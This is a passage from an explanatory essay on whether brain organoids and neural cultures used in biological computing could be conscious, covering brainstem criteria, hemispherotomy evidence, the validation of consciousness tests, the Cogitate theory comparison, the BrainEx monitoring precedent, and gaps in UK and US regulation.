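On all five views, a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working isn't sentient. Those who favour the midbrain think feelings arise there. Those who favour the cortex usually compare the brainstem to a computer's power cable, which lets a program run but isn't part of the program. Birch doesn't consider today's organoids sentience candidates because they have no working brainstem. Their size isn't his reason, since he considers bees candidates and a bee has only about a million neurons.

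Birch's rule is that an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops, or connects to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. The brainstem must include the midbrain, but an artificial substitute that did the same job would also count. He suggests that governments could ban this type of organoid, temporarily or indefinitely, or require researchers to justify each project, as they must for animal experiments. He warns against banning organoids indiscriminately, because experiments could use them instead of mice, which are clearly sentient.

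The rule has several strengths. It relies on a family of theories rather than one scientist's proposal, and researchers could look for sleep-wake cycles in a recording. It also fits how doctors treat children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cortex missing. Some of these children smile and cry in response to what happens around them, and doctors don't assume they feel nothing. If a child with a midbrain and little cortex deserves the benefit of the doubt, an organoid with a working midbrain might too.

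But the agreement about brain death gives the rule only limited support, because it shows only that people need a brainstem to be sentient. Birch's claim that tissue with a brainstem would probably be sentient depends on the midbrain theories. Someone who thinks the brainstem just keeps the rest of the brain active could reply that it wouldn't make tissue sentient without the other processes that sentience requires.

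Sleep-wake cycles are also an imperfect sign. Many unresponsive patients have them, and nobody knows how many of those patients are conscious. An engineer could produce something similar with a timer that stimulated a culture by day and left it alone at night, but that would hardly count as regulating arousal. Software that monitored a culture's activity and adjusted the stimulation to keep it alert would be harder to classify, because it would be closer to what a brainstem does and the rule doesn't define what counts as regulating arousal.

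A regulator could also misread the rule as permitting everything else. Birch says explicitly that a working brainstem is enough to make something a candidate, but that other features may be enough too. A cortical organoid kept active by drugs might worry a supporter of recurrent processing theory long before it had sleep-wake cycles. But the rule wouldn't automatically cover the assembloid with brainstem tissue that Annie Kathuria reported in 2025, because the brainstem tissue would have to regulate the other parts.

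### Islands of awareness

A cortical organoid resembles a piece of cortex cut off from everything else, a condition surgeons sometimes create in people. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask whether such isolated tissue could be conscious. They define an island of awareness as something whose experiences are neither shaped by sensory input nor expressible through movement. Writing with Croxford in 2024, Bayne was more sceptical about organoids.

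Some people remain conscious when almost completely isolated from the outside world. Ketamine can block sensation well enough for surgery but does not always end experience. In severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, a patient can lose all movement and much sensation, and can even appear brain-dead. Some patients later recalled being vividly conscious while paralysed.

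These cases show that a brain doesn't need a constant exchange with the world to be conscious. But all of these people had lived in a body before losing contact with it, so the cases leave open whether a brain that never had such an exchange could be conscious. All of them also had working brainstems.

Hemispherotomy comes closer to a culture's situation. Surgeons perform it on children with severe epilepsy when seizures start in one damaged half of the brain. They cut that half's connections to the thalamus, the brainstem and the other half, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. Afterwards the child is clearly conscious, thanks to the connected half. If the isolated half were conscious too, the child couldn't report it.

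In 2020 there was little evidence about what the isolated half of the brain does. Bayne and colleagues cite a scan of one child whose disconnected left hemisphere became active during a task, and nobody could explain the activity. They also note that a few connections may survive the surgery.

In experiments on isolated pieces of animal cortex, Igor Timofeev and colleagues found that a piece measuring 10 by 6 millimetres was mostly quiet, with a burst of activity about every 10 to 30 seconds. A larger piece, 30 by 20 millimetres, produced waves about once a second, much like those of dreamless sleep.

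In 2025 Michele Colombo, Marcello Massimini and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that human cortex behaves similarly. They recorded the EEG of ten awake children before and after hemispherotomy. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia, while the EEG of the connected half resembled wakefulness. The slow waves could persist for years.

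This is probably the best evidence about what human cortex does by itself. The isolated tissue had an intact blood supply and vastly more neurons than any organoid, and it had spent years as part of a child's brain. If even this tissue settles into a sleep-like state, a ball of cortical cells half a millimetre wide is unlikely to reach a more wakeful state unaided. The result supports the fourth premise of the case against.

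This finding doesn't prove that the isolated cortex was unconscious. The study included only ten children, and the tissue was already diseased. Slow waves also aren't a perfect sign of unconsciousness, since children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have very large ones while awake and responsive. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen object more generally in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* that an island can't show any of the signs researchers have used to check their measures of consciousness.

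It also matters why the isolated cortex falls into this state. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles that deeper brain structures might play. These structures might cause the cortex to become conscious, as lightning can cause a forest fire. Something else could then do the same job, just as a dropped cigarette can start a fire. Or their activity might be part of consciousness itself, so that no substitute acting on the cortex alone would be enough.

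If the first view is right, suitable drugs or electrical stimulation might be enough to wake an isolated cortex. Biological computers already receive frequent stimulation, but their builders choose it to carry information rather than to imitate arousal. Isolated tissue may lack more than arousal, though, since carbachol made the rat cultures of Colombi and colleagues look more awake but barely raised their PCI. A disconnected human hemisphere still has the layers and long-distance connections those cultures lacked, so it would be a much better test of whether a substitute for the brainstem could work.

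### A pain pathway in a dish

In 2025 Ji-il Kim, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Nature* that they had built the route that carries pain signals to the brain. They grew four organoids resembling the sensory neurons outside the spinal cord, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex, and fused them in a row to form an assembloid of about four million cells. When the team applied capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, the sensory neurons responded and activity spread along the chain.

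The team also altered a gene for a channel that sensory neurons use to fire. People without a working version of this channel can break a bone and feel no pain. When the team disabled the gene, activity in the four parts was no longer synchronised. A version of the gene that causes extreme pain in people made the activity more synchronised than usual.

This is nociception, the detection and signalling of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without pain. Someone whose spinal cord has been severed may pull a foot away from a pinprick without feeling anything, because the circuit for that reflex lies below the injury. Pain can also happen without nociception in the usual sense, as when an amputee feels pain in a missing hand. The assembloid's response to capsaicin therefore shows that it can carry the signal, but not that it feels pain.

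The reflex can't settle the matter, because the assembloid's signals also reach tissue resembling the cortex. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, gives a better reason for doubt in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*. She says the assembloid lacks the circuits that make pain unpleasant, and that without them there is no suffering. Some cases of brain damage support this distinction between sensing pain and being bothered by it, because the patients can recognise that a pinprick is painful and tell where it is, but say it doesn't bother them.

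But those people still feel the pinprick. So if the assembloid lacks the circuits for unpleasantness, that is a reason to think it doesn't suffer, but not by itself a reason to think it has no experiences. Charo's argument also holds only while the assembloid lacks those circuits, and researchers who study chronic pain would have good scientific reasons to add them.

The absence of pain receptors is even less reassuring. Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, point out that the brain has no pain receptors, so an organoid might not be vulnerable to pain, although the membranes around the brain do have them and might also develop. But receptors only start the signal. Birch uses phantom pain to argue that an organoid could develop pain circuits that become active without injury. Surgeons have also occasionally caused pain in awake patients by stimulating part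 of the insula directly. An electrode array stimulates tissue directly too, so if a culture ever had circuits that could produce pain, ordinary input might activate them.

Suffering doesn't have to involve pain. Koplin and Savulescu suggest that a conscious organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation. If so, leaving it unstimulated could be worse for it than using it for computing.

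## How could a test be validated when no culture is known to be conscious?

Validating a test means showing that its results track what it is meant to detect. This is easy for a pregnancy test, because researchers can wait to see whether a pregnancy develops. Researchers calibrated PCI on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. A neural culture can't say whether it was conscious, and nothing that happens later would reveal it. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) treat a test that would work for organoids as something the field has yet to develop.

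### Two error rates that nobody can measure

A test's sensitivity is the share of conscious subjects it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of unconscious subjects it correctly clears. Measuring both in cultures would require some cultures already known to be conscious and others already known not to be. Researchers have neither, so they can't say how often a test would miss a conscious culture (a false negative) or flag an unconscious one (a false positive).

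Researchers can partly validate a test by counting its false positives. Most researchers think the flat cultures in use today aren't conscious. If they assume this is true, they can count every positive result from such a culture as a false positive. The count is only as reliable as that assumption, and it wouldn't apply to larger or more brain-like cultures, which people most want to test.

Missed cases can't be checked in a similar way, because no culture exists that most researchers agree is conscious. A test that always came back negative would seem perfectly accurate on today's cultures, and it would still seem so if a laboratory one day grew a culture that could suffer.

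Error rates from patients can't be used for cultures either, because a deaf patient and a culture with badly placed electrodes fail the test for different reasons, and there is no reason to expect those failures to be equally common.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 types of culture are conscious, and that a test has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The test would flag 95 of the 100 conscious types, but also 5% of the 99,900 that are not, or 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged types would be conscious, so a positive result should raise the probability that a type is conscious from 0.1% to about 1.9%.

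If 10,000 of the 100,000 types were conscious, the test would flag 9,500 of them and 4,500 of the rest. Someone who starts at 10% should therefore go up to about 68%. The general formula is:

P(conscious | positive) = s·p / (s·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p))

Here p is the probability before the test, s is the sensitivity and f is the specificity.

Two people who trust this test equally could still disagree about whether a flagged culture is probably conscious, because they may start from different probabilities and would have trouble agreeing on one. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) says current evidence suggests that consciousness in organoids is unlikely, and reports that some experts think organoids could never develop it. Anyone completely certain of that has a starting probability of zero, which no number of positive results would change.

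All of this assumes that the two error rates are known. The next table shows what a positive result would imply if the test's true rates in cultures differed from the advertised 95%.

| True sensitivity | True specificity | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.9% | 68% |
| 95% | 50% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.05% | 5% |

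With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 80%, the test flags a fifth of conscious cultures and a fifth of unconscious ones, so the result carries no information. In the bottom row, a positive result should lower someone's confidence that the culture is conscious. This could happen with a test that looked for large, widespread bursts, which might flag very simple cultures more often because their neurons tend to fire all at once.

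Someone who doesn't know the test's sensitivity and specificity has to average over the possibilities. Say a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the test works on cultures with 95% sensitivity and specificity, and a 50% chance that it responds to some irrelevant feature. In the second case, it gives every culture of the same type the same result, conscious or not, and she thinks positive and negative are equally likely. If she starts with a 10% probability that a culture is conscious, a positive result raises it to about 23%, compared with 68% if she were certain the test worked.

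Repeating the test barely helps without evidence that it works on cultures. If she knew that it worked and that its errors were independent, a second positive result would raise her estimate from 68% to almost 98%. Given her doubts about the test, it raises her estimate only from 23% to about 24%, because a test that responds to an irrelevant feature would give the same answer again.

### Extending tests outwards from people

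Tim Bayne, Anil Seth, Marcello Massimini and colleagues proposed a way to gather such evidence, called the iterative natural kind strategy, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024). A natural kind is a category whose members share an underlying nature, whatever people believe about them.

People didn't need a perfect test to start identifying gold, for example. For thousands of years, they identified it by its colour, weight, softness and resistance to tarnish. None of these signs was reliable alone, since pyrite has the right colour and lead is soft and heavy. But the signs tended to occur together, and scientists eventually found that this was because every gold atom has 79 protons. They could then recognise gold even where the usual signs were missing, as in the tiny particles that turn some stained glass red.

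Researchers following the strategy would start with every test that seems plausible and apply them all to the same subjects. They would see which tests tended to agree and look for a mechanism that explained the agreement. Then they would revise or drop the tests that didn't fit, and repeat. Bayne and his colleagues suggest starting with the subjects most similar to healthy adults and gradually moving to less similar ones. For cultures, the tests might eventually include an adapted PCI and the pattern-breaking tests that Melloni and Dehaene proposed.

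In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch (2024) object to this order because it isn't clear what "closest" means. A coma patient has a human brain but may show no behaviour, while an octopus solves problems with a very different brain. They also find some of the proposal's judgements odd, such as rating PCI as potentially usable on AI and on xenobots (tiny living machines made from frog cells), but not on birds.

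Some researchers would include a wide range of animals from the start. They can give many plausible tests to animals of different species and ages. Some of these tests check whether an animal can learn to connect two events separated by a gap, or whether it seems to know how confident it should be. Others look for signs of dreaming, such as the changing skin patterns of a sleeping octopus. Researchers can combine many of these tests with methods that separate conscious from unconscious processing in people, such as showing an image too briefly to be noticed.

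This would improve the strategy, but tests could still agree without tracking consciousness. In people, being conscious usually goes together with being awake, paying attention and forming memories, so the tests might agree because they all detect a healthy, alert brain. Brown and colleagues ask whether PCI tracks experience or only states such as coma and wakefulness.

Tests that agree in people could easily disagree in a culture. A culture might learn a task and respond to a broken pattern, yet have a low PCI and no sleep-wake cycle. Researchers couldn't use the tests' agreement in people to decide which result to believe.

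Brown and colleagues reply that uncertainty about what a test measures is no reason to abandon it at the outset. They say researchers should study why results cluster and improve the tests as they learn more. This is a good answer for patients and animals, where there is a lot left to learn and each new group tested is fairly similar to those already tested.

Extending a test step by step from healthy adults works less well for cultures, because they are several steps away and each step depends on the ones before. Suppose researchers had to extend a test from healthy adults to patients, then to infants, other mammals, slices of cortex and finally cultures. If each of the five steps independently had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five were sound would be only 59%.

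### Building up from simple cultures

Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, would start with cultures instead of people, who they argue are awkward subjects for this research. A volunteer who reports an experience also uses attention, memory and either speech or movement, all of which produce brain activity of their own. Scientists therefore struggle to work out how much of the activity that accompanies an experience belongs to the experience itself. A flat culture has no speech or movement areas to add unrelated activity.

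Researchers on this programme would look for a proposed marker in people, animals and cultures of varying complexity, and record where it appeared. If they found the marker in people but never in animals or cultures, despite a rigorous search, it might depend on structures that only people have. If it appeared in a culture only after they added another kind of cell or changed the stimulation, they would learn something about what the marker requires. Kagan and colleagues suggest calling this approach "experimental neuroethics".

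Kagan and colleagues' main example is neural criticality, a balance between order and disorder. In a network near this balance, each spike triggers about one more on average. If each spike triggered fewer, activity would die out, and if it triggered many more, activity would soon spread through the whole network. Other researchers had proposed criticality as a sign of consciousness in patients. In 2023, Forough Habibollahi and colleagues found near-critical activity in flat cultures, especially when the cultures were connected to a simulated game. Kagan and colleagues conclude that criticality alone can't serve as a marker of consciousness.

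This conclusion follows only if the cultures weren't conscious, and a marker is supposed to help people find out whether they were. Someone who trusted criticality as a marker could argue instead that the cultures might be conscious.

The direction of the argument depends on what a person was more confident about beforehand. Someone might start with a 60% chance that criticality is enough for consciousness and, independently, a 1% chance that flat cultures are conscious. After learning that the cultures are near-critical, she should lower the chance that criticality is enough to about 1.5% and raise the chance that the cultures are conscious to only about 2.5%. If she had started with a 30% chance that the cultures were conscious, she should raise it to about 52%.

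Kagan and colleagues say that simple cultures are useful for finding out which measured properties can arise without complex neural structures. Criticality evidently can, whether or not the cultures are conscious. The experiment therefore shows that criticality isn't a sign of a complex brain, but concluding that it isn't a sign of experience requires assuming that the cultures aren't conscious.

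The programme is also better at eliminating markers than at confirming them. In the University of Melbourne's *Cells in a dish can play games, but are they aware?*, co-author Lomax Boyd says it would help to identify when biological systems may develop morally relevant states. But a marker that simple cultures lack could indicate some other feature they lack, such as layers or long-distance connections, rather than consciousness. The question will become more pressing as researchers build more complex cultures, but they will also have less reason to assume that those cultures are unconscious, which will make the method less reliable.

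Kagan and Loeffler work for Cortical Labs, and Kagan owns shares in it. A company that sells neural cultures benefits when people assume the cultures feel nothing, so it would be better if researchers without that interest decided which cultures to treat as unconscious.

### What the 2025 test of two theories found

With a correct theory of consciousness, researchers would know what to look for in a culture, but they are far from agreeing on one. Cleeremans and colleagues cite a very inclusive review that identified more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They also cite a survey of experiments on these theories, in which only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory and only 7% tested more than one.

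In the Cogitate Consortium's 2025 comparison of workspace theory and integrated information theory, supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to agree in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Only the neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and recorded magnetic fields from the brains of another 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone watched for a few target images, but the most important analyses used images that required no response, so that the results would reflect seeing the images more than responding to them.

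The theories differ over where in the brain conscious information should be. Workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, while integrated information theory places experience mainly towards the back. Software could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using recordings from electrodes implanted at the back, and about 70% using those from the front, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also tell which way a face was pointing from activity at the back. It did this only slightly better than chance from activity at the front, and with only one recording method, which may have picked up signals from elsewhere. The participants could see which way the faces pointed, so their prefrontal cortex may not have represented everything they experienced.

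Integrated information theory also predicted activity at the back of the brain that lasted as long as the image did. Of the 657 electrodes there, 25 showed such activity, which was enough for the prediction to pass. Workspace theory predicted one burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there showed this pattern.

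Integrated information theory predicted that visual areas would stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasted. The researchers found only brief synchrony, but they had few electrodes in the early visual areas and might have missed some. Using their planned measure, they also didn't find the link that workspace theory predicted between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. They did find it with a second measure, which they had not planned as a critical test.

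The consortium did not declare a winner, but the more serious limitation for cultures is that the experiment didn't test the central claims of either theory. Each theory has a core idea (Φ or the workspace) and a proposal about where the human brain implements it. The consortium says the core ideas are difficult to test directly, so it tested the proposed locations. A flat culture has neither a prefrontal cortex nor a back of the brain, so only the untested core ideas would apply to it.

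Given the missing second burst, a test that looks for such bursts in a culture might miss changes in experience. Until there is better evidence, researchers could report what a test result would mean under each theory, so that readers can weigh the answers by how much they trust each theory.

### Is integrated information theory testable?

More than 100 academics have gone further and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They first did so in a 2023 open letter, warning that organoids in dishes would probably count as conscious under the theory. Many of them signed a longer critique by IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025), *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*. The signatories include Axel Cleeremans and Stephen Fleming, who had worked with Bayne on the strategy for extending tests, and Tristan Bekinschtein, who helped invent the local-global test.

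Critics mainly object that experiments test only secondary parts of the theory. Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so researchers test other claims, such as that the back of the cortex is important for consciousness. Many other theories also include that claim, as the Cogitate Consortium acknowledges. Confirming such a claim does little to support the unusual claim that any system with enough Φ is conscious, whatever it's made of.

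Supporters point out that the theory explains why the cerebellum contributes so little to consciousness despite having so many neurons. It consists of many small circuits that barely influence one another. Critics can reply that scientists already knew the cerebellum contributes little, and that other theories can explain this too.

The theory also makes the much riskier prediction that silent neurons contribute to experience, but only while they are able to fire. Someone could test this by temporarily disabling a group of silent neurons in a person's visual cortex, leaving the brain's activity unchanged, and asking the person whether anything looked different. Most other theories imply that nothing would.

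Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examined the charge of pseudoscience and what the field could learn from the clash. The charge seems too strong, because the theory made a testable and fairly distinctive prediction about lasting synchrony, which failed. But supporters could respond by changing their account of the brain and keeping the core idea, so the critics are right that the core idea is well protected from refutation.

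The dispute matters less for cultures than it seems to. A culture cannot report whether it is conscious, so no experiment can use such a report to check what integrated information theory or workspace theory implies about a flat culture. Any theory's answer about cultures depends on evidence from people and animals, and on the assumption that what holds for them also holds for cultures.

### Controls that researchers could run now

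Some of the uncertainty comes from ordinary experimental error, which researchers could reduce without settling these disputes. For example, they could test a culture before adding an anaesthetic, while the drug is present, and after washing it out. If a marker disappears in people under anaesthesia but stays strong in a culture exposed to the same concentration of the drug, it probably measures something different in the culture.

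A drop in the marker would be harder to interpret. Many anaesthetics quieten neurons, so almost any measure of activity might fall. Researchers could compare the anaesthetic with a drug that works differently but reduces firing by the same amount. They could also try ketamine, which leaves PCI high in people.

Even if a culture responded to every drug as a human brain does, that would show only that the drugs affect its circuits and the brain's in similar ways. The anesthetic ether stops a Venus flytrap from closing, but Cleeremans and colleagues say we have little reason to think the plant perceives its surroundings, even though it is sensitive to them.

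Researchers could also check a test by running it on cells other than neurons. DishBrain's kidney cells were an easy control because they don't fire, so they are simple to tell apart from neurons. Heart muscle cells would be a harder control, since they fire and pass the signal to their neighbours. If a sheet of heart cells passed a test for consciousness, researchers would have to give up the test or take seriously the idea that heart tissue has experiences. If the cells failed, researchers would know that the test requires more than spreading electrical activity.

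Researchers know every connection in a simulated network, so they can check whether their software correctly measures how the parts influence one another. They can also add features one at a time to find the simplest network that passes the test. But people disagree about whether a simulation can be conscious. Under workspace theory, a simulation that performed the right computations would be conscious. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the computer running the simulation, and ordinary computers have very little of the right kind. Researchers could avoid this dispute by using simulations too simple to contain a workspace.

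Researchers should also fix the test's cut-off before they see the final results. The Cogitate Consortium used a third of its participants to refine the analysis and the other two-thirds to test the predictions, and researchers could divide cultures and controls the same way. If 300 controls all tested negative, they could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for controls of that kind was no more than about 1%. The rate for a new type of organoid could still be much higher.

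None of these controls measures how often a test would miss a conscious culture. The nearest substitute for a culture known to be conscious is an awake animal. Researchers could put an array like the one in a CL1 on the cortex of a mouse and see whether 60 electrodes over a few square millimetres can distinguish waking from deep anaesthesia. If not, a negative result from a culture on the same kind of array would mean very little. If so, the equipment could at least detect the marker in a brain that most people accept is conscious, though a conscious culture might not have the same marker.

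## How would cultures be checked during and after use?

Ordinary use changes a biological computer, so one reassuring test at the start isn't enough. Its owner would have to keep testing it during the months it spends on electrodes, but some of the most informative tests kill the tissue.

### What the electrodes can monitor

The electrodes that run the task can also record how often nearby neurons fire and whether neurons in different parts of the culture fire together. Between tasks, researchers can send test pulses and measure how complex the response is, as PCI does in patients. They can also test the nutrient fluid for signs of cell health, because living cells use up glucose and oxygen, and dying cells leak enzymes.

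Firing rates mostly reflect cell health. A falling rate may mean that cells are dying or losing contact with the electrodes, while a normal rate shows that the neurons are alive, as they are in every working culture. Synchrony is slightly more relevant to consciousness, because many theories require neurons to influence one another. But very simple cultures also fire in unison, and carbachol reduced synchrony in rat cultures while barely raising their PCI. The response to test pulses is more relevant, at least for people who accept a theory that links it to consciousness.

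All of this is harder to measure while a task is running. If the electrodes pulse 40 times a second, much of the recorded activity is a reaction to the pulses. Researchers would need to pause the task regularly, perhaps for ten minutes a day, to record the culture without stimulation and then send a few test pulses through the same electrodes each time. They couldn't use many test pulses, because those can also change the culture.

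They could also look for a daily rhythm that continues while feeding, temperature and stimulation stay constant, since sleep-wake cycles are part of Birch's criterion for concern. Such a rhythm wouldn't be enough by itself, because most cells in the body have their own molecular clocks, including cells that have nothing to do with being awake.

### What requires killing the culture

After use, technicians can preserve the tissue, slice it thinly and stain it to see which cell types it contains and whether the cells form layers. They can also measure which genes each cell was using, which indicates what receptors it had, and use an electron microscope to see the connections between cells.

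| What researchers find | When | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate, glucose and oxygen use | during use | cell health |
| Synchrony | during use | maturity, and weakly consciousness |
| Response to test pulses | during use | consciousness, on some theories |
| A daily rhythm in constant conditions | during use | possibly arousal |
| Dying cells, damaged mitochondria | after use | cell health |
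| Receptors | after use | which chemicals the cells could detect |
| Cells typical of the thalamus or midbrain | after use | consciousness, if they were connected and active |
| Long-distance loops between regions | after use | consciousness, on most theories |

Receptors are easy to misread. A capsaicin receptor, for example, would suggest that nociception was possible, not that the culture felt pain. Cell health matters indirectly, because a low score from a dying culture is weak evidence about healthy cultures of the same type.

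These examinations come too late to protect the culture on the slide. A laboratory could grow several cultures from one batch and examine a different one each month while the others stay in use. This would give earlier warning, but organoids from the same batch can differ a lot, so a finding in one is only a rough guide to the rest.

### The BrainEx experiment

The best precedent for monitoring brain tissue with a plan to intervene is a Yale University experiment on the brains of dead pigs. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) describes BrainEx, a machine that pumps an oxygen-carrying blood substitute through an isolated brain. The team used brains that food-processing plants would otherwise have thrown away. They connected each brain to the machine four hours after the pig's death, warmed it to body temperature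 and kept the fluid flowing for six hours.

Cells survived much better in the 32 brains that received the full treatment than in those given a simpler fluid. The fully treated brains consumed oxygen and glucose again, and their blood vessels widened in response to a drug.

The fluid also contained drugs that block neural activity. Electrodes on the brain's surface recorded throughout, and the recording stayed flat. The researchers kept anaesthetics ready and would have cooled the brain, anaesthetised it or both if activity had returned across it. According to Medical Xpress (2019), everyone had agreed in advance that experiments involving revived activity across the brain could not go ahead without clear ethical standards and oversight.

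Afterwards, the team cut slices from the hippocampus and washed the drugs out of them. Individual neurons in the slices fired when the team passed current into them, and some received signals from other neurons without stimulation. Vrselja and colleagues think the drugs may explain why the cells worked but the brain showed no global activity. If so, the flat recording can't show what the brains would have done without the drugs. The recording is still good evidence that they weren't conscious during the experiment, since people lose consciousness within seconds when blood stops reaching the brain and its global activity ceases.

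BrainEx also shows why neither kind of check is enough on its own. The surgeons removed the brain above the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, so each specimen still had a cortex, a thalamus and a midbrain. The stained slices alone would have shown nearly every part that the theories require, but the recording showed no organised activity.

The plan's main strength was its low threshold. The team decided beforehand to step in if it saw any organised global activity, without waiting for proof that a brain was conscious or choosing between theories of consciousness.

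The same threshold wouldn't work for a biological computer, because a culture with a flat recording can't compute anything. The computer's owner would have to distinguish ordinary activity from worrying activity, and no validated test can do that. The owner could set a provisional alarm by comparing each culture with its own past and with others of its type, but even a fairly accurate alarm would often go off falsely. A company that checked 1,000 cultures a week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per check, would get about ten a week.

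Later researchers have used similar machines with different aims. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes isolated brains that received a blood-based fluid, in some cases with a liver connected to the circuit. The researchers measured how well electrical activity survived, so its return was a good result. A computing company would also want its cultures to be more active, so it would have reason to welcome some of the changes the Yale team planned to suppress. It's hard to find a published experiment on neural cultures with a plan like BrainEx's.

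### Advice without thresholds

Two publications from 2023 offer more general advice on assessing cultures. Neither gives a threshold for concern or a rule for when to stop.

One is the framework for synthetic biological intelligence by Kagan and colleagues, which recommends that researchers first agree on terms, then look for objective measures of whatever matters morally and discuss with the public where the limits should be. Learning and goal-directed behaviour could be among those measures, but they aren't enough alone, because people with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, can respond correctly to objects they say they can't see. Kagan and colleagues found no evidence that PCI is suitable for cultures. They would most like a measure that indicates whether a system can have a wide range of good and bad experiences.

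They favour anticipatory governance, in which researchers and the public look for problems as a technology develops and adjust the rules as they learn. They think researchers will probably discover the right measures only by developing the technology further, and they object to precautions that would obstruct it. They may be right that simple cultures can't teach researchers everything they need to know. But the culture that reveals the limit may already be past it, which is a good reason to choose a provisional stopping point first. The BrainEx team chose one without a validated measure.

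The other is a review by cancer researchers and neurosurgeons in Pittsburgh. In *Human brain organoid code of conduct*, Hoppe, Habib and colleagues (2023) suggest monitoring organoids for the circuits and activity patterns that accompany consciousness in people, so that researchers needn't first agree on a definition of it. They think an adapted PCI might help, and that organoids might eventually need rules like those that protect laboratory animals from undue pain. They admit these would be hard to apply because an organoid can't wince or cry out. They say the pig brains raise new ethical questions, but don't propose adopting that experiment's safeguards.

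Hoppe and colleagues also want oversight to increase with an organoid's complexity. A laboratory could use their ranking to decide which cultures to watch most closely, but other experts would rank the cultures differently. Hoppe and colleagues place an organoid with a loose mixture of brain regions below one that resembles a single region, because the single region is better organised. Wood and colleagues worry more about organoids with several regions.

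### What existing rules require

UK law doesn't require anyone to check a neural culture for consciousness. The Human Tissue Act 2004 mainly protects the people who donate tissue. Jackson (2024) explains in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* that the Act's consent rules don't cover cell lines or cells that have divided in culture. Most brain organoids come from banked cell lines, and neither the Act nor health service rules require an ethics committee to approve research on them. Scientists do need a licence if they derive new stem cells from embryos or transplant organoids into protected animals.

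The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026, confirms that no UK statute controls the creation or use of neural organoids, including those connected to computers. No statute controls the flat cultures on a CL1 either, because the Act excludes anything made from human cells outside the body.

The council, an independent advisory body, thinks new legislation would be premature because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. It recommends shared guidance and better records, since even individual institutions may not consistently record their work on organoids. It also wants the government to explore how future laws could regulate emerging biotechnologies. The guidance was still in early discussions in July 2026, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

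Jackson chaired the working group behind the council's report, although in 2024 she had called the light regulation of organoids increasingly untenable. That view is compatible with the report if guidance comes soon. But guidance written for universities and ethics committees may have little influence on a company that rents out cultures.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the best-known international guidelines, which are voluntary. It set out its exemption for brain organoids in the 2021 edition, where it also asked researchers to be alert to ethical issues as organoids mature or as scientists join several together. The society updated the guidelines in 2025 to deal with stem-cell models of embryos, so the exemption appears to have survived.

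The United States has a similar gap. Hank Greely pointed out in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that separate committees review research on people and on animals, but organoids are neither. According to Heidt's *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models*, an earlier US National Academies report suggested that existing oversight was sufficient.

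In November 2025 Sergiu Pașca and other scientists, ethicists and lawyers called in *Science* for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide, the progress of this field". Such a process could reveal worrying developments, but it wouldn't necessarily include the power to inspect a laboratory or halt an experiment. Pașca and Greely held a meeting on the subject the same month. Greely told The Scientist beforehand that he didn't expect it to solve the outstanding problems, but hoped it might help create a framework for handling them.

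Birch has suggested that the UK committee that advises on animal experiments should also review research on potentially sentient organoids. Its members could weigh the two kinds of research against each other and recommend organoids in place of animals where appropriate. Jackson sees the merit in this but prefers a new committee, partly because no profession can judge the welfare of an organoid as vets can judge that of a mouse. At first, her committee would only monitor the field and advise the government.

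None of this is a rule for commercial computing. Jackson describes UK law in detail and discusses biological computing, but identifies no rule specific to it. Companies must respect the terms on which they obtained their cells. For example, a European stem cell bank makes users sign an agreement that lists research as an acceptable use and forbids identifying donors. Terms like these might keep some cell lines out of commercial computers, but they protect donors and wouldn't oblige a company to monitor its cultures.

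Companies also have a reason not to test their cultures for consciousness. Jackson warns that if people could treat organoids as non-sentient whenever the evidence was uncertain, they would have an incentive not to learn more. A company that never tested its product could keep saying there was no evidence of consciousness, and would avoid a finding that might force it to withdraw the product. Voluntary monitoring would be more credible if someone outside the company chose the tests and saw the results.

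### What should follow a positive result

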